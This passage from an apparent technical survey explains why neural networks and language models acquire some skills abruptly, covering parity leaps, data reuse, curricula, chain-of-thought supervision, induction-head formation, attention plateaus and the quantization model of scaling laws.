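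They simulated this target with *d* = 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples. After two steps on the same batch, the weights began to line up with the hidden direction, while a network that got a fresh batch at every step learned nothing. Earlier theory estimates that training on each example only once takes around *d*² examples, or 25 million here. For a wide class of targets, reusing batches reduces the number of examples needed to a multiple of *d*, however large the leap. This disproved a conjecture in Abbe's 2023 paper that the reduction would be smaller.

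After the first step in this example, the weights are still unrelated to the hidden direction. The only progress is that the model has slightly memorized individual training examples, so a probe tested on new inputs would presumably detect nothing.

Reuse doesn't help with every target. If *y* is an even function of *z*, flipping the sign of *z* leaves *y* unchanged, so *z* times any power of *y* averages to zero. The product z₁z₂z₃ has the same problem, because flipping the signs of two of its inputs doesn't change it.

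Data reuse may matter for language models even though pretraining makes few passes over its data. Dandi and colleagues argue that real datasets contain many near-copies of the same example, so even a single pass would behave somewhat like reuse. That's plausible for text, but their proof covers only independent Gaussian inputs.

### Changing the loss

A different loss can also detect a useful variable that squared error misses. For example, the target z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃, with inputs equally likely to be +1 or −1, has a leap of 2 because every monomial has at least two variables. When z₂ is +1, the target is 3 in a quarter of cases and −1 in the rest. These values average to zero, so z₂ looks useless under squared error.

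The gradient of the absolute error, |*f* − *y*|, depends only on whether the output *f* is too high or too low. While *f* is near zero, the sign of *y* determines which. When z₂ is +1, the sign is positive in a quarter of cases and negative in the rest, so it averages −½ and z₂ can be detected from the start. The sign of the target, written as a sum of monomials, is ½(−z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃), which has a leap of 1.

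*On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) shows that, in general, the computation required still grows as *d* to the power of a leap, but the leap now depends on the loss. For some targets with *P* relevant inputs, the leap is *P* − 1 under squared error and 1 under absolute error. With ten relevant inputs out of 100, that means 10¹⁸ steps under squared error and 100 under absolute error, ignoring constants.

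Joshi and colleagues show that no choice of loss helps when the answer has only two possible values. If *y* is always +1 or −1, then *y*² is 1 and *y*³ is *y*, so transforming the answer adds no information, and a parity keeps its full leap. When there are many possible answers, the usual language-model loss probably already provides most of the benefit, because its gradient has a separate term for each candidate token and those terms can be combined into any function of the answer.

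### The targets that stay hard

*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) gives the limit of any such trick for Gaussian inputs. At each stage, the learner may apply any function to the answer and the directions it has already found. The step's size is the lowest degree *k* at which some polynomial in the remaining directions correlates with that function's output. The generative leap *k*\* is the largest step in the sequence.

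They prove that a broad class of algorithms needs about *d*^(*k*\*/2) examples, or *d* if that is larger, and they give an algorithm that succeeds with that many. The algorithm compares pairs of examples, builds a matrix from them, and reads the hidden directions off the matrix, which differs from ordinary neural-network training.

Most targets are easy by this measure. The generative leap is at most 2 for every polynomial and for every fixed function that a ReLU network of any depth can compute. For example, the product z₁z₂z₃ has a leap of at most 2 because its square correlates with z₁². Two steps of gradient descent on a reused batch fail to learn it, but it isn't fundamentally hard.

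The *sign* of z₁z₂z₃ is hard to learn because squaring it always gives 1. The sign of a product of *r* inputs has a generative leap of *r*, the same as its ordinary leap. For *r* = 4 and *d* = 100, the best algorithm in the class needs about 10,000 examples, which is fewer than the million or so that single-use gradient descent needs but still many more than *d*.

Damian and colleagues also show that such targets are fragile. Replacing the relevant inputs with random mixtures of those inputs almost always gives a generative leap of 2 or less. As with the small input biases discussed earlier, this shows only that a signal exists, and it may be very weak. The constant factor in the number of examples needed can also be large. They describe a target whose first stage reveals a set of directions but not how to rotate them, and they expect learning the rotation to take a number of examples exponential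 in *r*.

Any change to the training rule helps least when the answer is parity-like and has two values. Changing the data helps more with parities.

### Easy examples first

Biased inputs reveal which variables a parity depends on, but a network trained only on them does badly on fair inputs. Suppose each of 100 inputs is +1 in 39 cases out of 40. A typical example then contains two or three −1s. The network never trains on an example with about fifty, which is the typical number when inputs are fair.

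Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, therefore trained first on biased inputs and then on fair ones. Their target was the parity of 20 out of 100 input variables. With the bias above, the parity averages about 0.38 when a relevant input is +1 and −0.38 when it is −1. It averages 0.36 whichever value an irrelevant input takes, so the 20 relevant inputs are easy to identify.

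With the easy stage, the network learned the parity in 16,000 epochs, but without it, the network was still at chance after 25,000. For one version of the method, with a specially chosen loss, the total computation provably grows roughly as *d*³*k*⁸, so the number of variables *k* is no longer in the exponent.

Their learning curves also show that a sudden change on a plot can be misleading. During the easy stage, the error on fair inputs stayed at chance. It dropped quickly after the switch, so the plateau lasted as long as the first stage. When they removed the bias gradually instead, the error on fair inputs fell slowly, with no hidden phase. The target was the same in both cases, so whether the skill seemed to arrive at once depended only on the schedule of examples.

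Easy examples help a model learn hard ones only if the labels of both depend on the same inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel construct a target that is one parity when few inputs are +1 and an unrelated parity otherwise. Training on the first kind of example does not help the model learn the second. Every schedule with a fixed number of stages fails on some target of this type.

The method also needs a supply of correctly answered examples with whatever bias the trainer wants, but text mixes easy and hard cases together. In principle, this should weaken the clue without removing it, because fair examples of a parity don't shift the average in either direction, so a minority of easy ones can still determine the direction of the gradient. The mixture does add noise, which slows learning.

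### Many related tasks at once

In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) found a speedup that requires no easy examples. They trained small transformers on sequences of inputs and answers connected by a hidden rule that changes from one sequence to the next. In the two-variable parity task, for instance, the answer is the product of two of ten input variables, and the network has to work out which two from the earlier examples in the sequence. Other tasks used three-variable parities, linear functions and several kinds of curve.

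The table gives the average number of training steps before the loss left its plateau, for each number of tasks the network trained on together.

| Number of tasks | Two-variable parity | Three-variable parity | Linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 1,000,000 | over 1,000,000 | 35,600 |
| 2 | 26,500 | 60,300 | 13,800 |
| 3 | 6,600 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 3,200 | 1,900 |

Every step used the same total amount of data, so with six tasks each one got a sixth of it. The network left the plateau on linear functions after seeing about 1/110 as many examples of them as it needed when it trained on them alone.

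Kim and colleagues think the tasks share a component that is slow to learn, and that learning it causes the long plateau. To test this, they trained a network on one task until it left the plateau, then switched it to another task, where the plateau was much shorter. They also reproduced the effect in an ordinary two-layer network that predicted several outputs from the same hidden features.

The researchers don't know what the shared component is. An obvious candidate is an induction head, which models use to continue repeated sequences, but pretraining a network on a lookup task that needs one did not noticeably shorten the other plateaus. The benefit also doesn't extend to every task. A task based on random automata (simple machines that generate strings of symbols) sped up learning on the other tasks, but its own plateau stayed as long as before.

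During the plateau, accuracy on two-variable parities was about 55%, slightly above chance, because the network had learned the best guess available without using the earlier examples. If five of the ten inputs are −1, for example, 25 of the 45 possible pairs have a product of −1, so −1 is the better guess. There's no sign that the later skill depends on this way of guessing, so it probably doesn't count as a precursor.

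Pretraining on text is an extreme case of training on many tasks, and Kim and colleagues suggest this variety partly explains why language models train so well. They saw the same shortening in a small experiment with word-selection tasks. If they are right, measuring how long a skill takes to learn on its own will badly overestimate how long it takes within a language model.

### Writing down the intermediate answers

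The most direct way to break up a leap is to include intermediate results in the training examples. The parity z₁z₂z₃z₄, for example, has a leap of 4. But if each training example also contains *a* = z₁z₂ and *b* = z₃z₄, the network can learn *a* and *b* from two inputs each and the answer as *a* × *b*, so no step involves more than two variables.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analyzed how a one-layer transformer learns parity. They arranged the parity as a tree of two-variable products, which the network writes out one at a time before giving the answer. The training loss covers every product as well as the final answer.

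In the first version, the network is always given the correct earlier products while it learns the next one. A single gradient step is then enough, given somewhat more than *d*² examples, because multiplying an intermediate product by the two values it came from always gives 1, whereas multiplying it by any other pair gives +1 and −1 about equally often. The average over the examples is therefore large only for the correct pair, so the attention weights on those two values grow. The network can learn all the products in the tree at the same time.

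In the second version, the network has to use the products it computed earlier, and mistakes at the bottom of the tree make everything above them wrong. If a check blanks out later steps until the earlier ones carry information, training succeeds in log₂ *k* steps, one for each level of the tree, so a 32-variable parity takes five.

The experiments used 32 relevant variables out of 64 and smaller training steps. The network that learned only from final answers did no better than always outputting zero. The one that relied on its own products without the check got better at some of them, but its final answers stayed at chance. Both versions covered by the proofs succeeded. When the network was given correct earlier products, its error on the written steps fell steadily while its final answer stayed at chance, and the final answer improved rapidly once the network had learned the last level.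 Someone grading only final answers would have seen a sudden jump, although most of the skill was already visible in the written steps.

Kim and Suzuki made their network unusually well suited to the task. Its attention depends only on position, and a built-in function turns the average of two values into their product. Their proof therefore shows how writing out steps helps a network find the right inputs, but it assumes the network can already combine them.

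### The globality barrier

The leap is hard to apply to language because text tokens are not independent. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure that works for any input. The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of tokens you need to see, along with a count of how often each token occurs in the input, to get non-negligible information about the answer. Non-negligible here means that the tokens and counts together have mutual information with the answer of at least 1/*n*^*c* for an input of length *n* and some constant *c*. They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance only if this number of tokens stays fixed as the input gets longer.

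Globality concerns only the start of learning. The target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap of 3 but a globality of 1, because z₁ alone helps predict it.

Abbe and colleagues' main example is a puzzle about whether two marked points in a network are connected. The input lists the network's links, which join 2*n* points into either one ring or two rings of *n* points each. Any *n* − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least *n*. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the puzzle for *n* of 7 or more within 100,000 training steps, and the difficulty rose steeply with *n* in models with 25 and 85 million weights too. Abbe and colleagues also proved that learning fails for large *n* in a closely related version with three rings.

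If the training data shows the route from one marked point link by link, each step only requires finding the next link, so the globality drops to 3. Transformers trained on such data learned the puzzle easily. Writing a parity as running products (z₁, z₁z₂, z₁z₂z₃ and so on) likewise lowers its globality from *k* to 2.

Room to write isn't enough by itself. They extended their proof to a network that may write whatever it likes before answering but gets feedback only on the answer. It still fails, since no first step makes the answer more likely to be right until the others exist. (The result is about networks trained from scratch. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that already gets some answers right.)

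The form of the steps also matters. A network that had learned to trace routes of 6 links failed on routes of 12, but succeeded when researchers restricted it to the question and its latest step. A model can therefore learn every step and still fail on larger problems.

### A half-trained teacher

Intermediate steps can also come from another network's training. In distillation, a student network learns to match a teacher's outputs. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues studied students that learn from a series of the teacher's checkpoints instead of only the last one (*Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, 2024). This sped up learning on parities, where they also proved that the student needs fewer examples.

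A fully trained teacher outputs the parity, which the student could already get from the correct answers. A half-trained teacher's outputs are wrong, but they presumably still correlate with individual relevant inputs because its weights on those inputs have started to grow. That would give the student a smaller step to learn. Panigrahi and colleagues found that the final checkpoint doesn't provide this information, which exists only partway through training.

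This is some of the best evidence that a network can learn something usable during a plateau. Researchers who track hidden progress usually have to argue that their measure matters, but here the hidden progress helped another network learn faster.

### Whether ordinary text supplies the steps

The structure of pretraining text may partly serve as a curriculum, even though nobody arranges the text as one. Cagnetta and Wyart study this in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024) with an artificial language. A hidden symbol at the top of a tree expands into several lower symbols, each of which expands again, until the bottom row forms the text. The same symbol can expand in several ways, just as a noun phrase can be "the dog" or "my old neighbor".

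Nearby tokens usually share a symbol just above them, so they correlate more strongly than distant tokens, which share only a symbol near the top. It takes about 1/*c*² examples to distinguish a correlation of size *c* from chance. If correlations at three successive ranges were 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027, detecting them would take roughly 11, 120 and 1,400 examples.

Each range reveals another level of the tree. Two expansions of the same symbol predict the surrounding text in the same way, so a network can group them and in effect recover the symbol. It can then look for patterns among symbols instead of the much larger number of token combinations. This lets it reach the deepest structure by a small step from the level below rather than a very large leap from the raw text.

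The theory predicts that a longer context helps only once there's enough training text to reveal correlations at that distance. Cagnetta and Wyart found this pattern in models trained on Shakespeare's plays. Panigrahi and colleagues probed teacher networks on tasks more complex than parity and found that the learned features captured longer and longer stretches of context as training went on. Both results fit the theory, though long-range features could also come later for other reasons, such as needing more layers to compute.

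A hierarchy alone doesn't guarantee these clues. Kim and Suzuki's parity task also has a tree structure, but with fair inputs, no single input or pair of inputs correlates with the value at the top. Cagnetta and Wyart's grammar does provide clues because its rules are random, and random rules almost always leave some correlation between the levels. Grammar in real languages probably resembles their model in this respect, but it's less clear that calculation or search does.

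The hard cases are skills whose intermediate steps people seldom write down. An invoice shows the total but not the carries from the addition. A record of a chess game lists the moves but not the lines the players rejected, and a travel guide lists two towns as connected by rail without tracing every link. Such text gives the model only the answer, as in the failed experiments on parities and rings.

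Models can learn some of these skills in small steps by other routes. For example, partial knowledge of addition already improves predictions. A skill is most likely to arrive in one large jump if the training text leaves out its intermediate steps, its parts don't improve predictions on their own, and neither easier cases nor related tasks help the model find which inputs matter.

Even many worked examples may not teach the skill that a test measures. Kim and Suzuki's network learned to write out a chain of products, and it must do so again for each new problem. To answer immediately, it would have to do all those steps internally, which the worked examples don't directly train. Under the definition used here, solving a problem with written steps and solving it without them are separate capabilities. The first can develop gradually while a test that allows only a one-token answer shows no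 improvement.

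## Attention patterns and the sudden start of in-context skills

Some skills appear abruptly even though the model can practice them constantly on ordinary text. The best-studied example is continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the same text. This is an in-context skill, meaning that the model learns from its input without any change to its weights. Such skills depend on attention because the model has to find the relevant part of the text before it can use it.

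### How an induction head works

Suppose a model has read "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs" and has to predict the next token. (For simplicity, treat each word as one token.) Knowledge of English alone would leave thousands of possible surnames. An induction head makes "Dursley" much more likely, in three steps:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, looks one position back from every token and adds what it finds to the activations. The activations at "Dursley" now record that the token before it was "Mrs".
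2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head, in a later layer, looks for a position whose record matches the current token. It finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that without the record made in the first step, "Dursley" and the second "Mrs" share no information, so attention has nothing to match. A single head could match the second "Mrs" to the first, but copying from there would only predict "Mrs" again. The records are of little use for copying until a later head searches them, although a previous-token head can help in other ways, such as joining fragments of words.

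Researchers find induction heads by giving a model the same random sequence of tokens twice. The model can't have memorized such a sequence, so it can predict the second copy only by looking back at the first. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token it should copy.

### The jump that Olsson and colleagues found

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In-context learning improved suddenly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the same window in which induction heads formed. The training loss also fell faster for a while, leaving a visible bump in its curve. Most single skills are useful too rarely to show up in the loss curve, but the copying that induction heads do is useful almost everywhere. In one standard training corpus, nearly a third of tokens complete a pair that has already occurred in the same stretch of text.

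Predictions on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel changed as the mechanism would suggest. The models got much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys" when the phrase came up again. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Barez and colleagues note that timing alone can't show that the heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues also tested the link by changing the architecture. One-layer models normally never show the sudden improvement, since they have no earlier layer to record the previous token. The researchers removed the need for that layer by letting each head match against a mixture of the current token and the one before it. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. In small models made only of attention layers, removing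 the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models was only correlational, with as few as 15 checkpoints per model. Olsson and colleagues also raised the possibility that the heads and the improvement both result from something more general, such as the model learning to combine its layers.

Later work with more closely spaced checkpoints found a slight gap between the two heads. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that previous-token attention in two models jumped from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, and induction followed within the same window. The precursor therefore formed only slightly earlier, and it also formed abruptly. The study also found that the structure of the weights did not reliably predict which head would become the previous-token head.

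The date of the jump is much easier to predict. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that it depends on the batch size *B* (the number of sequences per training step) and the context length *C* (the number of tokens per sequence):

tokens before induction heads form ≈ 573,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the predicted start is at about 46 million tokens. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, as in the Pythia models, it is at about 820 million. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed start times across models of 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. Runs with different seeds also had similar start times. An abrupt change can be quite regular, and these settings can be used to forecast it without any precursor.

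No special batch of text seems to trigger the jump either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to forming induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. Highly influential examples from before or after the jump worked just as well when moved into the window where the heads form.

### Three parts learned together

The two heads have to learn more than two things. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) separated these in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* using a method they call clamping, in which they supplied some parts of the mechanism throughout training and watched how the network learned the rest.

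In one experiment, small two-layer transformers were given two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, whose label they had to predict. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorizing them didn't help. With five possible labels, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The networks soon reached 50% accuracy by choosing between the two labels in the sequence, stayed there for a long time, and then rose quickly to almost 100%.

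The table shows what happened to the loss when the researchers clamped different parts of a network with a single induction head.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
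| Copying | The previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| The previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the matching of the current token to the earlier records, and the copying of the label to the output. The loss still jumped in both cases where two of these parts remained to be learned together, but it fell more or less smoothly in both cases where only one remained. The same happens when the learned quantity is a product of three numbers, for the reason given earlier for a product of two.

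Most earlier work had concentrated on matching and assumed copying was easy. The clamped networks showed that either could cause the delay. Using more characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the jump in the full network. This is good evidence that matching and copying are real parts of the skill, since a division chosen only for convenience would be unlikely to separate the two effects so cleanly.

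Clamping shows how each part can be learned separately when the others already work, so it doesn't establish that the parts grow smoothly in an ordinary run. In an ordinary run, the other parts are still poor before the jump, so each part is of little use on its own and receives only a weak gradient.

Muşat and colleagues simplified the problem further, to a network whose weights can be described throughout training by 19 numbers. Only three become large, and they correspond closely to the three parts above. When the researchers trained only those three, the network learned at almost the same pace. They proved that, in this restricted case, the three numbers always emerge in the same order and the total time this takes grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples it. A plot of these numbers would show the head forming in stages, whereas a plot of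 the loss would show mainly the drop at the end.

A partial score, such as the 50% plateau, can come from a different method than the one that eventually solves the task. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers that first predict from how often each token has occurred in the context, and only later from which token followed which. In these models, the simpler method appeared to delay the better one. Choosing at random between two labels may similarly contribute nothing to the induction head that replaces it.

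### A plateau that ends when attention is right

Gopalani and Hu studied a task that needs only one attention pattern. The network takes 16 numbers between 1 and 16 and outputs 16 answers. The first answer is a copy of the first number, and each later answer is the sum, modulo 17, of the number in that position and the one before it. If the input begins 5, 9, 14, the output begins 5, 14, 6.

Knowing only one of the two numbers barely helps. If that number is 9, the sum can be anything except 9, so the network can rule out one of the 17 values. This reduces the best achievable loss on that answer by about 2%. In the terms used earlier, this is almost a leap of two variables.

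On the plateau, the one-layer network got the copied number right but not the sums. Its answers also became repetitive. About 80% of them were the same as the next one, and the activations at different positions were almost identical. The network learned partial solutions to other tasks too. When adding numbers of up to four digits, it learned the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1, before the others.

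The share of attention on the relevant numbers rose from near zero to about 0.8 during training, and it started rising well before the loss dropped. Measuring this early change requires knowing which numbers the network should attend to.

To test whether attention was delaying learning, they strengthened it at the correct positions during training, which made the network learn sooner. Weakening it there made the network learn much later. They then fixed parts from a fully trained network in place and trained the rest from scratch. The plateau disappeared when they fixed the trained attention layer and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens). It remained when they instead fixed the trained feedforward layer, which processes each position separately after attention. It also remained when they fixed the trained embeddings and output layer, so the embeddings don't explain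 why the plateau disappeared in the first case.

A difference in the tasks explains the apparent conflict with Singh's result that supplying previous-token attention left the jump almost unchanged. Once a network attends to the right two numbers, it only has to learn to add them, but an induction head with the right first-layer attention still has to learn matching and copying.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain why attention can take so long to learn. In their simplest model, the answer depends on one of *T* tokens, each a list of *m* numbers. Let *w* measure how well the model converts the relevant token into the answer, and let *a* measure how strongly it favors that token over the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they change at the rates

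d*w*/d*t* = (1 + *a*)/(*T*√*m*)

d*a*/d*t* = *w*/(*T*√*m*)

The conversion has to improve first, because attention gets no signal while *w* is zero. After that, the conversion and attention speed each other up. Both signals are weak at first because the relevant token gets only 1/*T* of the attention. Repeating that token several times in the context shortens the plateau in proportion.

These equations also suggest why supplying attention helps more than supplying the later layers. If all the attention is on the right token from the start, the signal for *w* is *T* times stronger and the loss falls without a plateau. If instead the conversion is perfect from the start, the full equations still give a wait proportional to *T* while attention shifts to the right token. That wait is shorter than before, so this simple model doesn't reproduce Gopalani and Hu's experiment exactly.

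Gopalani and Hu also checked real language models, but only for the side effects. In several Pythia models, the activations at different positions became almost identical within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, they were very similar at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and much less similar by step 600. This shows that the repetitive early stage occurs in large models, but not that learning the right attention pattern ends it.

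### Putting later attention into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues tested attention more directly in language models. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, with ten seeds of each size. The tasks included copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people named in a sentence receives something.

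They used a single prompt for each task and dated the skill to the first checkpoint where the correct token was the most likely. The probability of that token jumped between neighboring checkpoints, and the date varied widely with the seed. Completing a repeated word, which needs little more than an induction head, came early even in small models. The irregular dates for copying a string are compatible with Aoyama's regular dates for induction heads, because a model can have the heads and still not use them well enough to solve a particular prompt.

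"Abruptly" is imprecise here, because a model reads about 2 billion tokens in the 1,000 steps between most neighboring checkpoints. That is nearly as much text as Olsson's models read during the whole period in which they formed induction heads.

In the patching experiment described earlier, the researchers first inserted later attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump, one head at a time. They then inserted the patterns from the 16 heads that had raised the probability of the correct token most, and together these recovered most of the jump. For these prompts, the earlier checkpoint therefore already had part of what the task required, even though its score was flat and it gave the correct token a very low probability.

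How much of the mechanism the older model already had is less clear, because the inserted patterns contain much of the solution. In a copying task, a pattern that points to the token to be copied already locates it, so the older model only has to pass that token on. In the sentence about two people, a head in the older model attended mostly to "John", and the later pattern moved most of that attention to "Mary", the correct answer. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure success. They patched only the checkpoint immediately before each jump. Patching much older checkpoints with the same patterns would show whether the rest of the mechanism had developed long before the jump or only shortly before it.

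A model can also improve suddenly on one prompt without gaining the whole skill at once. The same model became able to solve different prompts for the same copying task at different times. The 16 most important heads for one prompt overlapped with those for another by 23% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that models learn how to copy separately from when to copy.

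They got clearer results on artificial tasks, where they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, each of 16 output bits was a parity of three input bits, and a one-layer transformer learned the outputs one at a time, each suddenly. When the researchers biased attention toward the relevant bits, the network learned almost immediately. With parities of eight bits, it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bias, but learned the task in under 1,000 with it. Finding the relevant inputs was evidently harder than combining them, as the theory of leaps suggests.

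Context length had a similar effect. In another task, each cell in a row depended only on three neighboring cells in the previous row. Networks learned the task easily when the rows were short, but with 512 cells they made no progress in 10,000 steps. Biasing attention toward the relevant cells reduced the plateau to about 100 steps, whatever the row length.

### A jump with the amount of data

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, make the stronger claim that attention can change discontinuously with no precursor. They analyzed the previous-token part of an induction head, using a network with one attention head whose task is to output the previous token at each position. They asked how the attention pattern a trained network should end up with depends on the number of training sequences.

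The answer differs between softmax and linear attention. Standard transformers use softmax attention, in which the attention weights from each position are positive and add up to one. Linear attention, a simplification common in theoretical work, omits this normalization.

With softmax attention, networks trained on fewer than about 300 sequences attended equally to every token. At around 300, they switched to attending mainly to the previous token, and the loss dropped discontinuously. With linear attention, the networks at first ignored the context. With more data, they attended to all tokens equally, and from about 400 sequences they shifted gradually toward the previous token. Networks trained in the usual way closely matched the theory.

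The discontinuity arises from a tradeoff between two solutions. Equal attention requires only small weights, which the theory favors, while attending to the previous token fits the data better. Each extra training sequence increases the importance of fit. With softmax attention, both solutions exist for a range of data sizes, and the optimum switches directly from equal attention to previous-token attention at the threshold. For sequences of length *L*, the threshold grows roughly as *L*(ln *L*)².

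Lavie and colleagues conclude that the onset of copying in softmax attention is inherently unpredictable from observable quantities. That conclusion is too strong if it refers to monitoring a training run, because their theory compares finished networks trained on different amounts of data and does not describe how one network changes during training. Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, so a network that ends up copying must pass through intermediate attention patterns, even if quickly. The distinction also matters for linear attention, since Gopalani and Hu's networks used it and still improved abruptly during training.

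The result is more convincing for comparisons between fully trained networks. A researcher could find no trace of copying in the attention of networks trained on 100, 200 and 290 sequences, yet see it in one trained on 310. The theory predicts where the switch will happen, but only for someone who already knows the task and the solution. It also assumes very wide networks with a single layer, and Lavie and colleagues have not yet worked out whether the jump still occurs when a second layer uses the first layer's output.

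### From copying to other in-context skills

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, including tasks where the answer isn't in the prompt. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model has to produce "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. If such skills developed from induction heads, their start should depend on the same jump.

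Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by removing most of the incentive to copy. They trained two models with a billion weights each on the same text, but for one they left out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. By step 5,000, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the other. Leaving out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

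On 34 tasks whose answers can't be found by copying, the ordinary model finished at 20.6% and the model with little training in copying at 19.5%. When the correct answer was kept out of the prompt's examples, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the other scored 22.1%. Both models began to learn these tasks at about the same time, although only the ordinary one went through the usual jump.

Şahin and colleagues also reexamined the measure behind the original finding, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. It rose suddenly in the ordinary model, but the sudden rise disappeared when they counted only text where neither token could be copied. The jump therefore seems to come from copying, although the earlier measure made it look like a general improvement in in-context learning.

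Both models did poorly on many of the tasks, averaging around 5% on translating words, so the comparison may not hold for stronger models. The second model also still did some copying, and one of its heads gradually reached a high prefix-matching score over 1,800 steps. A comparison at 2.8 billion weights gave similar results.

Function-vector heads, which carry information about which task the examples illustrate, appear to matter more than induction heads for tasks like the one about capitals. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that the two kinds of head are distinct but correlated. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that function-vector heads emerge later than induction heads in models with 3 billion weights. Some may even start out as induction heads, which would make induction heads a plausible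 precursor. But function-vector heads still developed in Şahin's model, where induction heads were few and weak, so they probably don't depend on the usual jump.

Even for copying, the attention heads that form early differ in part from those a finished model uses. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined three models with about a billion active weights. Induction heads appeared within roughly the first 2% of training, but only about a third of the heads in the early and final sets combined belonged to both. Tracing a finished model's induction heads back through training would therefore miss many of those that first produced the skill.

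Attention can also change late in the training of a large model. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted retrieval heads, which fetch relevant information from earlier in a text, at 45 checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model. The count stayed at about 100 until the model had read about 2 trillion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold. The checkpoints came from a single run and were on average more than 80 billion tokens apart, so the rise could have been quite slow by the standards of the small experiments. The count also measures attention patterns, not the model's ability to find information, which may have improved before the rise, during it or not at all.

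## How many small jumps add up to a smooth loss curve

Induction heads leave a visible bump in the training loss, but few other skills do. The loss falls smoothly for most of pretraining, even though many skills appear abruptly. This can happen if a model learns a very large number of skills at different times. Suppose there are 10,000 skills, each of which matters for one token in 10,000 and cuts the loss on that token from 3 to 1 in a single step. Each jump then lowers the average loss by only 0.0002, which is too small to see against the random variation between batches.

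This explains why the jumps don't show up in the total loss, but not why the total loss curve has its particular shape. The loss of language models roughly follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in model size or training time cuts the reducible part of the loss by the same factor.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derived a power law from three assumptions:

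1. Predicting text requires many separate skills, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a skill or not, with nothing in between.
2. Models learn the most frequently useful skills first.
3. The frequencies follow a power law. The *k*-th most common skill helps with a share *p*_*k* of tokens, proportional to *k*^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

Suppose also that each token depends on one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on its tokens from *b* to *a*. After the first *n* skills, only the tokens that need a rarer skill still have the higher loss:

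*L*_*n* − *a* = (*b* − *a*)(*p*_(*n*+1) + *p*_(*n*+2) + …)

For large *n*, the sum is close to a constant times the integral of *k*^−(α+1) from *n* to infinity, which is *n*^(−α)/α. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to *n*^(−α). The table shows the case α = 1, where *p*_*k* is about 0.61/*k*².

| Skills learned | Reducible loss remaining | Share of the remainder that the next skill removes |
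|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 61% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.1% |

The first few jumps would be obvious on a plot, but later ones would not, even on a logarithmic scale, because for any α, once a model has learned *n* skills, the next one removes only about α/*n* of the remaining loss.

To predict loss from model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of weights. The number of skills a model can hold is then proportional to its number of weights, *N*, and the loss falls as *N*^(−α). For training time, they assume that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn. Learning the *n*-th skill then takes a number of steps proportional to *n*^(α+1), so after *S* steps the loss has fallen as *S*^(−α/(α+1)). Performance on each individual skill still jumps as model size or training time increases.

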